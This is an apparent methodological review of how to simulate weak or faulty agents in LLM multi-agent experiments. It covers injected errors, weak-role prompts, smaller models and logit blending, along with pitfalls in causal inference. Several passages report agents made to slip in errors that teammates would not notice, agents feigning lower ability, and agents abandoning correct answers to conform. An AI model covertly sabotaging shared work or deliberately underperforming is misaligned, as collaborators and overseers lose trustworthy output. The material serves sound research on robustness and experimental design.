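*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares instructing an agent to make errors with inserting errors from outside, to see how well a team of agents copes with one faulty member. The researchers tested six existing team designs on up to four tasks: writing code, solving arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translating ambiguous sentences, and judging which of two chatbots gave the better reply. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now old models. One agent at a time was faulty, and the others didn't know.

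One method, AutoTransform, rewrites the agent's profile, the part of its prompt that describes its job. GPT-3.5 identifies the agent's task from the profile and lists ways to do it wrong without the other agents noticing. It then writes a new profile that keeps the job but adds these ways of doing it wrong. With the new profile, the agent produces the mistakes itself. This is an instructed role, though a far more specific one than "you are weak".

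The other method, AutoInject, leaves the profile alone and intercepts the agent's messages to insert errors. Its two settings are $P_m$, the probability that a message receives errors, and $P_e$, the share of lines or sentences in that message that GPT-3.5 replaces with wrong ones. By default, $P_m$ is 1 and $P_e$ is 0.2, so every message has errors in a fifth of its lines or sentences. If both were 0.2, about 4% of the agent's lines would be faulty.

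Huang and colleagues needed AutoInject because a rewritten profile can't guarantee a particular number or type of errors. An agent told to put syntax errors in 20% of its lines may put them in 5% or 40%, since its output is partly random. Without control over the rate, the researchers couldn't have varied one property of the errors at a time.

With that control, they found that raising the share of faulty messages did more harm than raising the number of errors in each message. Code that ran but did the wrong thing, such as a loop that starts at the wrong number, did more harm than code with broken syntax. When the share of faulty lines rose from 0.4 to 0.6, three of the six teams did better, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections.

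### Which method did more damage?

The table shows how many points the teams lost on average, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Backbone | Rewritten profile | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.42 | 12.12 |
| GPT-4o | 18.22 | 11.28 |

With GPT-3.5, inserting errors did slightly more damage than rewriting the agent's profile, but with GPT-4o it did much less. Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the GPT-3.5 result. As the conversation grew longer, the faulty agent lost track of its instruction to err and followed other agents' requests to fix the mistakes, a form of role drift. It also sometimes produced no errors, partly because its profile demanded errors that nobody would notice. GPT-4o was better at following the faulty profile.

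The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for the GPT-3.5 half of the reversal is weak. The gap is only 0.7 points and depends on a single task. Inserted errors did more harm than profile rewriting only in code generation with GPT-3.5. Profile rewriting did more harm in every other case, across both models.

More importantly, the damage from rewritten profiles rose by about 60% when the backbone went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, while the damage from inserted errors hardly changed. An experimenter who checks a weak role on one model therefore can't assume that the role will be equally weak on another.

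The comparison is also confounded because GPT-3.5 wrote the inserted errors even for the GPT-4o teams, whereas a GPT-4o agent with a rewritten profile made up its own. GPT-4o teammates may have found GPT-3.5's errors easier to spot. Having GPT-4o write the inserted errors too would have tested this.

These figures are losses in the team's final score, so they don't measure how often the faulty agent erred. An agent that makes few errors but defends them well could do as much harm as one that makes many. For example, a comment marking a bug as fixed could lead all six systems to accept code that was still wrong.

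The loss also depended heavily on how the team was organized. Averaged over both methods, teams in which a higher-level agent compared several answers lost 5.5 points, teams of equals lost 10.5, and teams that passed work down a chain lost 23.7.

Inserted errors sometimes improved the result. With them, a debate team running on GPT-3.5 got up to 12.1% better at judging replies. Huang and colleagues suggest that an obvious error can make the other agents recheck the work, or can move a debate forward when copies of the same model keep repeating themselves. In one programming example, an agent noticed only the inserted bug, but the corrected version it asked for also fixed an older one. So even an experimenter who knows exactly which errors were inserted still has to measure their effect.

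Most of the damage was also easy to undo. One three-agent programming team fell from 76.2% to 43.3% when its coder had a faulty profile. The researchers then told the agents to challenge each other's work and added another agent to check every message, which brought the team back to 75.0%. They point out that agents in most such teams share a model, so they usually have the knowledge to correct each other. A team might not recover as well if its faulty member were the only one with some of the necessary knowledge.

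Another drawback of inserting errors into an agent's messages is that the agent remains as capable as before. If its conversation partner asks about a faulty line, the agent may immediately recognise the problem and correct it, unless the experimenter alters that reply too.

### Using a less capable model

The most direct way to get an agent that doesn't know the answers is to use a smaller or older model. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) did this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Answering alone, these models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU, so they differed widely in ability without any role instructions.

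In each debate, three agents answered a question separately, then revised their answers after reading each other's reasoning. A majority vote decided the team's answer. Here is the accuracy of some of the teams before and after debate, averaged over five runs of 100 questions:

| Team | Common-sense questions | MMLU | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
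| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Wynn and colleagues conclude that a weaker agent can make stronger ones perform worse, even when outnumbered. The best evidence is a group of two Llamas and a Mistral, which lost 7 to 8 points. But three Llamas lost 3 to 4 points with no weaker member present, so the Mistral accounts for only about half of the drop. Two GPT agents and a Mistral lost at most 2.2 points, and the standard errors of those scores ranged from 1.3 to 2.8.

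Across the experiments, agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than the reverse. Wynn and colleagues suspect that training on human approval makes models too agreeable, but they didn't test this.

Before debate, a group of one GPT and two Mistrals got 90.2% of the word problems right, although a Mistral alone got 34.2%. At least one of two Mistrals can be right on at most 68.4% of problems, so GPT's answer must often have won without support from either Mistral. This could happen if all three answers differed and the tie went to GPT. Once the Mistrals had read each other's reasoning, they could agree on a wrong answer and outvote GPT.

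#### What else differs between models

According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), most experimenters still run every agent on the same model, and they usually assign personas by hand without testing them as a separate variable. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives a good reason for using one model, which is that a mixed team needs a separate baseline for each model. Models also differ in reply length, how well they keep to an answer format and how readily they agree, any of which could affect a debate.

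A low score may not reflect low ability. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that debate transcripts sometimes exceeded the space allotted to a model, which then returned an empty answer that counted as wrong. One model, which an experimenter could easily have mistaken for a weak agent, scored 24% on a set of questions but 82% when given more space.

Using different models doesn't guarantee different errors, either. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) argues that models trained on different data should have different strengths and weaknesses, and so make up for each other's limits. But in *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed teams of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only occasionally beat the best single-model team.

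### What would a prompted difference change?

Suppose Wynn and colleagues had replaced the Mistral agent with another copy of GPT-4o-mini and had found an instruction that lowered its MMLU score to 34%. The new team would pass the same accuracy check as the original, but the debate would probably change in several ways.

The weak agent would share its partners' gaps in knowledge, so it could rarely correct their errors. Ferreira and colleagues provide some evidence that real differences between agents help. When most of a team started with the wrong answer, debate overturned the majority 63.7% of the time in mixed teams and 42.9% of the time in teams running on one model.

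The wrong arguments would also come from GPT rather than Mistral. They might be more fluent and therefore more persuasive, which would make the instructed agent look more harmful than a genuinely weak one. Or GPT might argue less convincingly for answers it could tell were wrong. Nobody has run this comparison, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

Corrections would also be harder to interpret, because the instructed copy of GPT could have already known the right answer, while a Mistral usually didn't. One clear advantage of the prompted version is that the agents would no longer differ in model family.

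Ferreira and colleagues come closest to testing prompted differences against real ones. They ran more than 5,500 debates and controls on 23 small open models. In some teams, the agents shared a model but received different personas, which described styles of reasoning rather than levels of ability. The most extreme personas included a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Other teams combined different models without personas.

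Personas lowered accuracy even though none of them included an instruction to make errors. With three nearly identical personas, a team scored 4.3 points lower on word problems, 4.2 lower on MMLU and 7.3 lower on common-sense questions than in the same debate without personas. More varied personas did not lower accuracy further and recovered 2.9 points on MMLU, so the loss came mostly from having a persona at all.

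Teams of different models showed no such loss of accuracy. Their accuracy followed the ability of their members, from 93.7% for three strong models to 87.0% for three middling ones and 75.6% for three weak ones. So a persona can weaken an agent by accident. The loss was smaller for more capable models, so current large models may not show it.

Debate wasn't worthwhile even when the models really differed, though. Teams of three different models scored 1.04 points lower after debating than a simple vote over nine independent answers from the same models.

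### Training on errors

In *PS²*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) set an agent's level with a number instead of a description. They blend a strong model with a weak one they trained to make mistakes.

The weak model is a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, trained to produce wrong solutions like those GPT-4o was asked to write for a set of questions. Each of GPT-4o's solutions contained either a *conceptual error*, which comes from misunderstanding an idea, or a *procedural error*, which comes from carrying out the steps wrongly. This training required no answers from real pupils.

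They also trained versions on only one type of error. Given 12 ÷ (−4), the version trained on conceptual errors ignored the minus sign and answered 3. The version trained on procedural errors used the rule that dividing by a negative number means multiplying by its absolute value, and answered 48. That rule is surely a misunderstanding too, so the two types are less separate than their labels imply.

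To produce an intermediate pupil, Liu and colleagues run the weak model and a strong model (Llama with 3 or 8 billion parameters) on the same text. Before choosing the next word, each model gives every possible word a score called a *logit*. The method averages the two sets of scores:

$$z(p) = (1-p)\,z^{\text{weak}} + p\,z^{\text{strong}}$$

The software then turns the blended scores into probabilities and draws a word from them. The text comes entirely from the weak model when $p = 0$ and entirely from the strong model when $p = 1$.

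For example, suppose there are only two possible next words, one right and one wrong. The strong model scores the right word 3 higher than the wrong one, which gives it a probability of 95%. The weak model scores it 1 lower, which gives it 27%. With $p = 0.5$, the right word scores 1 higher and has a probability of 73%. With $p = 0.25$, the two words have equal scores, so the probability is 50%.

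The experimenter still has to find the right value of $p$ for a target score. Liu and colleagues try evenly spaced values, measure accuracy at each, and keep the value whose accuracy is closest to the score of real pupils at that level. Without a target score, they spread the levels evenly between 0 and 1. This is meant to put the levels in the right order, but it doesn't tie any of them to a particular kind of pupil.

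They offer a proof that the output moves steadily toward the strong model as $p$ rises. The proof gets the direction of one quantity wrong (the distance from the strong model falls as $p$ rises, reaching zero at $p = 1$), but its conclusion is correct. That conclusion doesn't imply that accuracy also rises steadily, so accuracy must be measured at each value of $p$.

#### Blending compared with prompting

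The blended pupils' accuracy rose with their level, whether there were three, five or seven levels. Prompted pupils at higher levels were sometimes less accurate than those at lower levels. One prompt gave the model a level number, and another listed topics and told the model that it knew only those. With the topic list, the lowest level had the highest accuracy, perhaps because the longer lists for higher levels distracted the model from the question.

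With the 3-billion-parameter model, question difficulty for the blended pupils correlated at 0.44 with difficulty for real pupils across 422 mathematics questions. The correlation was 0.38 with the level prompt, 0.31 for the same model without a role, and 0.11 with the list of topics. The level prompt contained little more than "You are a student of level 2", so a detailed description might have narrowed the gap.

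Liu and colleagues also tried to weaken the strong model by adding random noise. This lowered accuracy further but made the written answers less like those of real students. Similarly, random spoiling matched the Norwegian pupils' average but lost their pattern of errors. The benefit of training on errors was less clear. Blending in a small model trained this way, rather than the same model without that training, brought the answers closer to real students' on two measures but moved them further away on a third. A small model may therefore provide much of the realism even without training on errors.

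A blended agent isn't free of the strong model's knowledge, because the strong model affects every word whenever $p$ is above zero. The researchers also set $p$ using separate questions. In a discussion, both models would read the partner's correct explanations, and the agent's level could rise without any change in $p$. The method also needs access to both models' logits and a shared vocabulary, so it isn't available for most commercial models. (Adding a role vector to the activations has similar requirements.)

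### Withholding information

An experimenter can also leave the model unchanged and give the weak agent less information. The memory-limited reading simulator did this by removing the text and leaving a few notes. In a medical discussion, one agent might see a patient's full test results and the other only the symptoms.

When an agent is made weak by withholding information, the experimenter knows exactly what it hasn't been shown. The agent can't discover a withheld blood test result by reasoning or by dropping its role. But this works only for information that the model can't recall from training or work out from what remains, so withholding a biology textbook from a model trained on hundreds of them does very little.

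Telling a model to act as if it lacks information is still an instruction. The PS² study did this in the prompt with the list of topics.

Even with information withheld, a strong model may reason much better than a novice would. Removing half of a question's details also changes the task itself. In a study that Xiong and colleagues describe, Dueñas, Jimenez and Ferro removed more and more of the text from medical exam questions and recorded how ChatGPT's performance changed. Their best measure had a correlation of only about 0.29 with how hard real examinees found the questions, so the effect of losing information was only weakly related to ordinary difficulty.

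Withholding information suits experiments about unequal access to facts. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier research found that debate helped most clearly when one side had information the other lacked. To check that the withholding worked, the experimenter can ask the weak agent multiple-choice questions that depend entirely on the missing facts, on which it should score at chance.

### Pools of different models

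An experimenter who needs a class of simulated pupils can use many models instead of assigning many roles. Xiong and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues that grouped models of different families and sizes by ability and had them answer questions from a database course. The resulting estimates of question difficulty correlated at 0.348 with those from real students.

Model size alone is not enough to choose the members of such a pool. Among Xiong and colleagues' 13 models, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral gave the most informative answer probabilities on one medical exam, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama did so on the other. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* explains that dependable estimates of difficulty need a large sample that represents the target population, which here means the people the models replace. A dozen models with different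 scores may not meet either condition.

Researchers can combine a weaker model with instructions, as Acquaye and colleagues did when they instructed models of different strengths to play pupils at four levels. They caution that a model's ability to play an advanced pupil depends on its ability to solve the question itself, so a weak model limits how capable the most advanced simulated pupils can be.

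Another option is to have a model predict errors instead of making them. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* used real answers to sort pupils into five types. One type can explain why dividing by a fraction makes a number larger but can't work out 2/9 ÷ 3/4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then estimated how likely each type was to choose each option. An experimenter could draw a weak agent's answers from these probabilities without asking a strong model to fail. If the agent has to defend its answers, someone would still have to supply the reasoning behind each wrong one.

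### The methods compared

| Method | What the experimenter controls | What else changes | What to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The role text | Tone, answer format and willingness to follow the partner | Accuracy on this backbone, pattern of errors, and whether the role lasts |
| Less capable model | Which model the agent runs on | Style, length of replies and ability to follow instructions | Each model's score alone, and whether low scores come from formatting or lack of space |
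| Training on errors | The training examples and, in PS², the blend | General fluency, and possibly skills that should have stayed intact | Accuracy at each setting, and whether the errors match those of real people |
| Withheld information | Which facts the agent sees | The task itself, while reasoning stays strong | That the agent can't recall or infer the missing facts |
| Replaced messages | The rate, place and type of errors | Consistency between the altered message and the agent's later replies | That partners see the errors, and that the agent doesn't correct them |

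## What can an experiment conclude when roles rest on instruction alone?

When only an instruction makes an agent weak, an experiment can show that the instruction changed the outcome, but not that lower competence was the cause. The instruction may also have changed how the agent argues, how easily it gives in and how its partner treats it.

Suppose that two agents on the same backbone answer questions together and get 90% right. The experimenter then adds "you are weak at this" to one agent's prompt, and the pair's accuracy falls to 74%. To conclude that a less competent member cost the pair 16 points, the experimenter needs two premises:

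1. The instruction made the agent less competent.
2. The instruction changed nothing else that affects the pair's accuracy.

An accuracy check supports only the first premise, and only partly, because an agent that knows the right answers but chooses wrong ones also passes. Random assignment doesn't support the second premise either. It ensures that any difference beyond chance comes from the prompt, but the prompt may have had several effects at once.

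Sadness ratings after a sad film have the same limit, because they can't show whether the film also made viewers tired.

### What else a weak role can change

A weak-role prompt could affect a discussion in at least five ways besides lowering competence:

- **Confidence.** The agent may hedge so much that its partner ignores it even when it is right. Xu, Wen and colleagues found that models predicted lower scores for themselves as laypeople than as experts, although their accuracy hardly differed.
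- **Length.** A shorter reply gives the partner less reasoning to check, and a longer one may distract it.
- **Politeness.** An agent that keeps apologising may not point out its partner's mistakes.
- **Willingness to yield.** The agent may give up a correct answer as soon as its partner disagrees.
- **Its guess about the experimenter's aim.** The agent may do what it thinks the experimenter expects of a weak participant.

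The general problem is that a model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia demonstrated this with simulated shoppers in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023). They told GPT-4o-mini that it was a customer looking at a grocery product, varied the price from zero to twice the normal level, and asked what the customer had paid for the product last time. As the current price rose, the model gave higher past prices, higher prices for competing products, and later expiry dates.

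In an experiment with people, a randomly chosen price can't change what they paid last month. But a model makes up a simulated customer's past to fit the price. This may be why the model's purchases first rose and then fell as prices increased, while real people bought less.

By the same reasoning, the word "weak" may lead a model to imagine someone young, shy or used to being corrected. The experimenter wants to know the effect of lower competence alone, but the model may instead portray the kind of person who tends to be weak at biology.

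Specifying the other characteristics helps only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink, the simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less, and never if it cost more. Real shoppers respond less strictly to price. Adding more personal details to the prompts first reduced the model's errors, then increased them. An agent told to be weak but exactly as confident as its partner might likewise exaggerate its confidence.

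Gui and Toubia's preferred solution is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is random. This improved predictions for every model they tested, by 1% to over 60%. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, which may explain some of the improvement. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that revealing the experiment may alter the psychological process under study. Doing so could also help a weak agent guess the experimenter's aim.

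### A label can change trust by itself

Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, tested whether personas change how much agents influence each other when their opening answers stay the same. They used GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on 455 graduate-level science questions and 854 debatable claims, such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras. One agent's system prompt gave it a gender or race and told it to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities. The other agent had no persona but was told its partner's.

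The researchers used language models to write the opening answers in advance and reused them for every persona. On the science questions, one agent started with a correct answer and the other with a wrong one, with the sides reversed in half of the trials. Each agent then read the other's answer and could change its own. *Trustworthiness* was how often the agent without a persona switched to its partner's position. *Insistence* was how often the agent with the persona kept its own.

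On average, trustworthiness differed by 6.7 percentage points between the most and least trusted personas, and insistence by 4.7 points between the most and least insistent. On the science questions, Gemini adopted its partner's answer 40.8% of the time when the partner had no persona, 43.6% when the persona was a man and 54.4% when the persona was non-binary.

Some of this spread is chance, since one of five personas has to come last. GPT-4o's range of 1.3 points across genders on the same questions is too small to mean much. On the debatable claims, the difference between the two most extreme personas was statistically significant for all three models, but choosing the extremes after seeing the results makes significance easier to reach.

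Li and colleagues argue that differences in competence don't explain the results, because the agents' accuracy was fairly stable when they worked alone. This argument clearly holds only for Gemini, whose accuracy varied by 2.2 points across genders while its trustworthiness varied by 10.8. GPT-4o's accuracy varied more than its trustworthiness did. Giving DeepSeek a gender persona changed its accuracy by an average of 18 points.

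Their design provides a better argument. The partner read the same text whichever persona it was attributed to, so differences in trustworthiness can't come from what the agent with the persona knew. This argument doesn't work for insistence, because the agent with the persona had to judge the competing answers itself.

The personas were genders and races, so the study doesn't show how much the label "weak" would matter. But if labels that provide no information about competence can change trust, a label that marks an agent as unreliable probably can too. An experimenter can rule out this effect by hiding the label from the partner, but the label may still change how firmly the weak agent defends its answers.

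### Guessing the experimenter's aim

People in experiments often try to work out what the researcher hopes to find. Orne (1962) argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that they then tend to behave in ways that support the hypothesis. He called the cues that reveal the hypothesis *demand characteristics*. These include rumours, the instructions and the procedure itself, since anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the researcher expects a change. When Orne asked acquaintances to do five push-ups, those who had agreed to do a favour asked "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?"

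A weak-role prompt can make the expected result obvious. An agent told that it is weak and will discuss its answers with an expert can reasonably infer that it should give in.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that information about an experiment can greatly change how often an agent yields. The test adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after several others, secretly working with the experimenter, have all given the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt described a routine group task, but followed it 83.3% of the time when the prompt called the task a replication of the Asch experiment. In those replies, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it.

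Two Llama models almost never conformed under either description, so the effect depends on the model. Bose also notes that the experiment's name may have worked as an instruction to conform, whether or not the model recognised the experiment.

One sentence of persona text had effects just as large. Llama-3.3-70B conformed in 0.4% of trials when the prompt named the experiment, but in 46.2% when the prompt also described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. A sentence describing the model as sceptical and independent-minded eliminated conformity in all three models. Bose acknowledges that these sentences come close to telling the model what to do. A detailed weak-role prompt may contain similar phrases, such as "shy" or "looks up to classmates", which could lower the pair's accuracy without affecting what the agent knows.

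Such phrases can even determine the whole outcome. In another of Bose's tests, agreeable agents always granted a peer's costly request and disagreeable ones almost never did, whether or not the peer had first done them a favour. The experiment was supposed to measure the effect of the favour, but each persona made the agents' responses too uniform to show one.

#### How far the comparison with people goes

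Orne suspected that demand characteristics are strongest when they aren't too obvious, because people who notice exactly what the researcher wants may lean the other way to be honest. That doesn't seem to apply to gpt-oss-120B, which conformed when the prompt named the experiment.

Agents are easier to question than people. Orne recommended asking participants what they thought the experiment was about, but he recognised they might pretend not to know or base their answer on what they had just done. To avoid the second problem, he described the procedure to people who had not taken part and asked them what the researcher was trying to prove. With an agent, the experimenter can give a fresh copy the role text and a description of the procedure, ask what result the experimenter expects, and then discard the copy. If the copy predicts the actual result, demand characteristics are a plausible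 explanation but not a proven one, because the agent may never have used that prediction during the discussion.

Orne's research on hypnosis suggests a stronger test. He told people who couldn't be hypnotised to fake it. A hypnotist then tested them alongside hypnotised people without knowing who was faking. The fakers deceived even well-trained hypnotists. Where both groups behaved alike, cues in the situation could explain the behaviour without any special state of mind.

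An instructed weak agent is like Orne's fakers, because it acts as if it had a condition it doesn't have. An experiment whose only weak agents are instructed ones has no genuinely weak group to compare them with. A less capable model could provide that comparison, though it would also differ from the instructed agents in other ways.

### Dropping the runs that fail

If the agent plays its role in some runs and not in others, dropping the failed runs is a mistake. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain why in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. Random assignment makes the groups being compared similar on average before the treatment. Whether participants pass a check afterwards depends partly on the treatment and partly on what they were already like, so removing those who fail makes the groups dissimilar again. Montgomery and colleagues found that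 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had filtered or adjusted their results using something the treatment could have affected.

Their own experiment shows how badly this can go wrong. Participants read about a state supreme court judge, and some also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible US Supreme Court nominee. This information lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. But among participants who afterwards placed the judge close to their own political views, it appeared to raise support by 0.26. Reading about Trump had made people see the judge as more conservative, so the participants who placed her close to their own views were more conservative in the group that read about Trump than in the group that didn't.

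The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose that a weak role has no effect at all on a pair's accuracy. The experimenter runs 100 sets of questions under each prompt. Half are easy sets, on which pairs get 90% right, and half are hard sets, on which they get 70% right, so both groups average 80%. The weak agent fails the check whenever it scores too high, which happens on 40 of the 50 easy sets and 10 of the 50 hard ones. Dropping the failures leaves 10 easy sets and 40 hard ones under the weak role:

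$$\frac{10 \times 90 + 40 \times 70}{50} = 74$$

The neutral group still averages 80%, so the role appears to cost 6 points.

This is easier to fix with agents than with people. The experimenter can run every set of questions under both prompts, and drop a set from both groups or from neither. But if the compliance check uses the same run as the pair's result, luck can still bias the comparison. If the weak agent happens to make extra mistakes in a run, that run is more likely to pass the check, and it may also produce a worse discussion. It is safer to measure compliance beforehand and use new runs for the experiment. The conclusion will apply only to the sets that remain.

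With people, measuring something before the treatment can influence how they respond to the treatment, while measuring it afterwards can let the treatment affect the measurement. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. It doesn't arise for an agent if the experimenter measures first and discards that conversation before the treatment.

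Runs can also drop out of an analysis without anyone deciding to exclude them. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two groups, it refused 23.8% of the time without a persona but only about 2% of the time with either an agreeable or a disagreeable one. An analysis of the remaining replies would compare samples that had lost very different shares of their runs. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o's final accuracy was 10% higher when agents with Black personas began with the correct answer and agents with White personas with the wrong one than when the starting answers were reversed. That comparison includes only discussions that ended in agreement, and the personas may have affected which ones did.

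### If only 60% of runs comply

Montgomery and colleagues recommend comparing the groups as assigned, including participants who didn't comply. The result is the *intention-to-treat effect*. Suppose that an agent plays its weak role in 60% of runs, that pairs lose 10 points in those runs, and that nothing changes in the others. The average effect is

$$0.6 \times (-10) + 0.4 \times 0 = -6$$

This is the effect of giving the instruction. To estimate the effect in the runs that complied, known as the *complier average causal effect*, the experimenter can divide by the share that did:

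$$\frac{-6}{0.6} = -10$$

The division gives the right answer only if the instruction acts through competence alone. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that comply, $\delta$ the effect of lower competence in those runs, and $\gamma$ the effect of everything else that the instruction changes, which can occur in every run. Then the calculation gives

$$\frac{\pi\delta + \gamma}{\pi} = \delta + \frac{\gamma}{\pi}$$

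If the role text also makes the agent so hesitant that every pair loses another 3 points, the average effect is −9 and the division gives −15. If the text instead prompts the partner to check the agent's work, and every pair gains 3 points, the average effect is −3 and the division gives −5. The true effect of lower competence is −10 in both cases. Lower compliance makes the error larger. If 20% of runs complied, a side effect of 3 points would shift the estimate by 15 points.

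The calculation also assumes that each run complies either fully or not at all. If agents in the other 40% of runs are slightly weak, and their pairs lose 5 points, the average effect is −8 and dividing by 60% gives −13.3. Real runs will often fall in between, so the 60% figure may depend on how much weakness the experimenter counts as compliance.

In experiments on people, compliers are usually particular individuals, such as patients who will take a drug if a doctor assigns it. A language model agent, however, may play its role in one run and ignore it in the next, even on the same questions. The effect among compliers then applies to a set of runs, and another experiment may not produce a similar set.

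### Separating the label from the errors

The experimenter can test the second premise by varying the role text and the agent's error rate independently. Suppose that one agent's prompt has either a neutral label or a weak one. Its error rate is either 8% or 35%, matching the two prompts in the worked example, and the experimenter sets this rate by replacing the agent's answers. Both labels use the same questions and the same wrong answers. Here are some invented results for the pair's accuracy:

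| | 8% errors | 35% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral label | 90% | 82% |
| Weak label | 86% | 74% |

Each comparison supports a different claim:

| Comparison | Difference | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| More errors, neutral label | −8 points | A member who makes more errors lowers the pair's accuracy |
| Weak label, 8% errors | −4 points | The label lowers accuracy even though the agent makes no more errors |
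| Weak label, 35% errors | −8 points | The label also lowers accuracy when the agent often errs |
| Label's effect at 35% minus its effect at 8% | −4 points | The label makes the agent's errors more costly |
| Weak label and more errors together | −16 points | The label and the errors jointly lower accuracy |

An experiment that relies on instruction compares only the 90% and the 74%, a drop of 16 points. The errors account for 8 of those points with a neutral label and 12 with a weak label, so attributing all 16 to competence would overstate its effect in both cases.

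The results also depend on who writes the agent's messages. If the messages are identical under both labels, as Li and colleagues' opening answers were, the label can affect only how the partner responds, so the partner has to see the label. If the agent writes its own argument for its assigned answer, the label can also affect the argument's confidence, length and politeness.

In the simplest version, the pair stops after one exchange and the partner chooses their answer, so the experiment does not measure the agent's willingness to yield. To study that, the experimenter has to let the agent revise its answer, but then the "weak" label may affect both its judgment and its resistance to pressure.

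A third label, for a role unrelated to competence, would be useful because Ferreira and colleagues' debates suggest that having any persona can lower accuracy. Bose suggests using a bare name to test for this kind of effect. Estimating whether the label changes how harmful errors are takes more data than estimating the label's effect at one error rate. If the results in every cell are equally precise, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large, so the same precision requires twice as many runs.

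This design varies the agents' errors but not their knowledge, because the backbone model still encodes the answers. To support a claim about knowledge, the experimenter could assign each of the two labels to each of two models that differ in ability but are otherwise similar.

### When the instruction is the treatment

Many of these objections don't apply if the question is about the role prompt itself. A company deciding whether to describe one of its agents as a junior analyst wants to know how its system will perform with that text in the prompt. The average effect of −6 answers this, because it includes the runs in which the model doesn't follow the text and any effects on confidence or trust. The company doesn't need to divide by 0.6, and it needs an accuracy check only if it wants to know why performance changed.

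The same applies to research on how models react to labels. Li and colleagues could show that a gender label changes an agent's influence even if their agents didn't resemble real men or women. But they also compared their results with sociological findings about distrust of elites. That comparison depends on the resemblance, and their experiment provides little support for it.

An experimenter might also argue that an experiment about novices shouldn't hold confidence constant, because real novices are less confident than experts. This is reasonable if the question is what happens when a novice joins a team. But the agent then has to hedge, ask questions and give in about as much as real novices do, and the experimenter needs data on real novices to show that it does. The result would also reflect all the simulated differences between novices and experts, not just the difference in competence.

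A conclusion about a prompt applies to the wording, model and task that the experimenter tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score when it played the same bad pupil, for example, depended heavily on what else the researchers asked of it. To support a claim about weak-role prompts in general, an experimenter should therefore write many of them and treat them as a sample, as Miller treats test questions.
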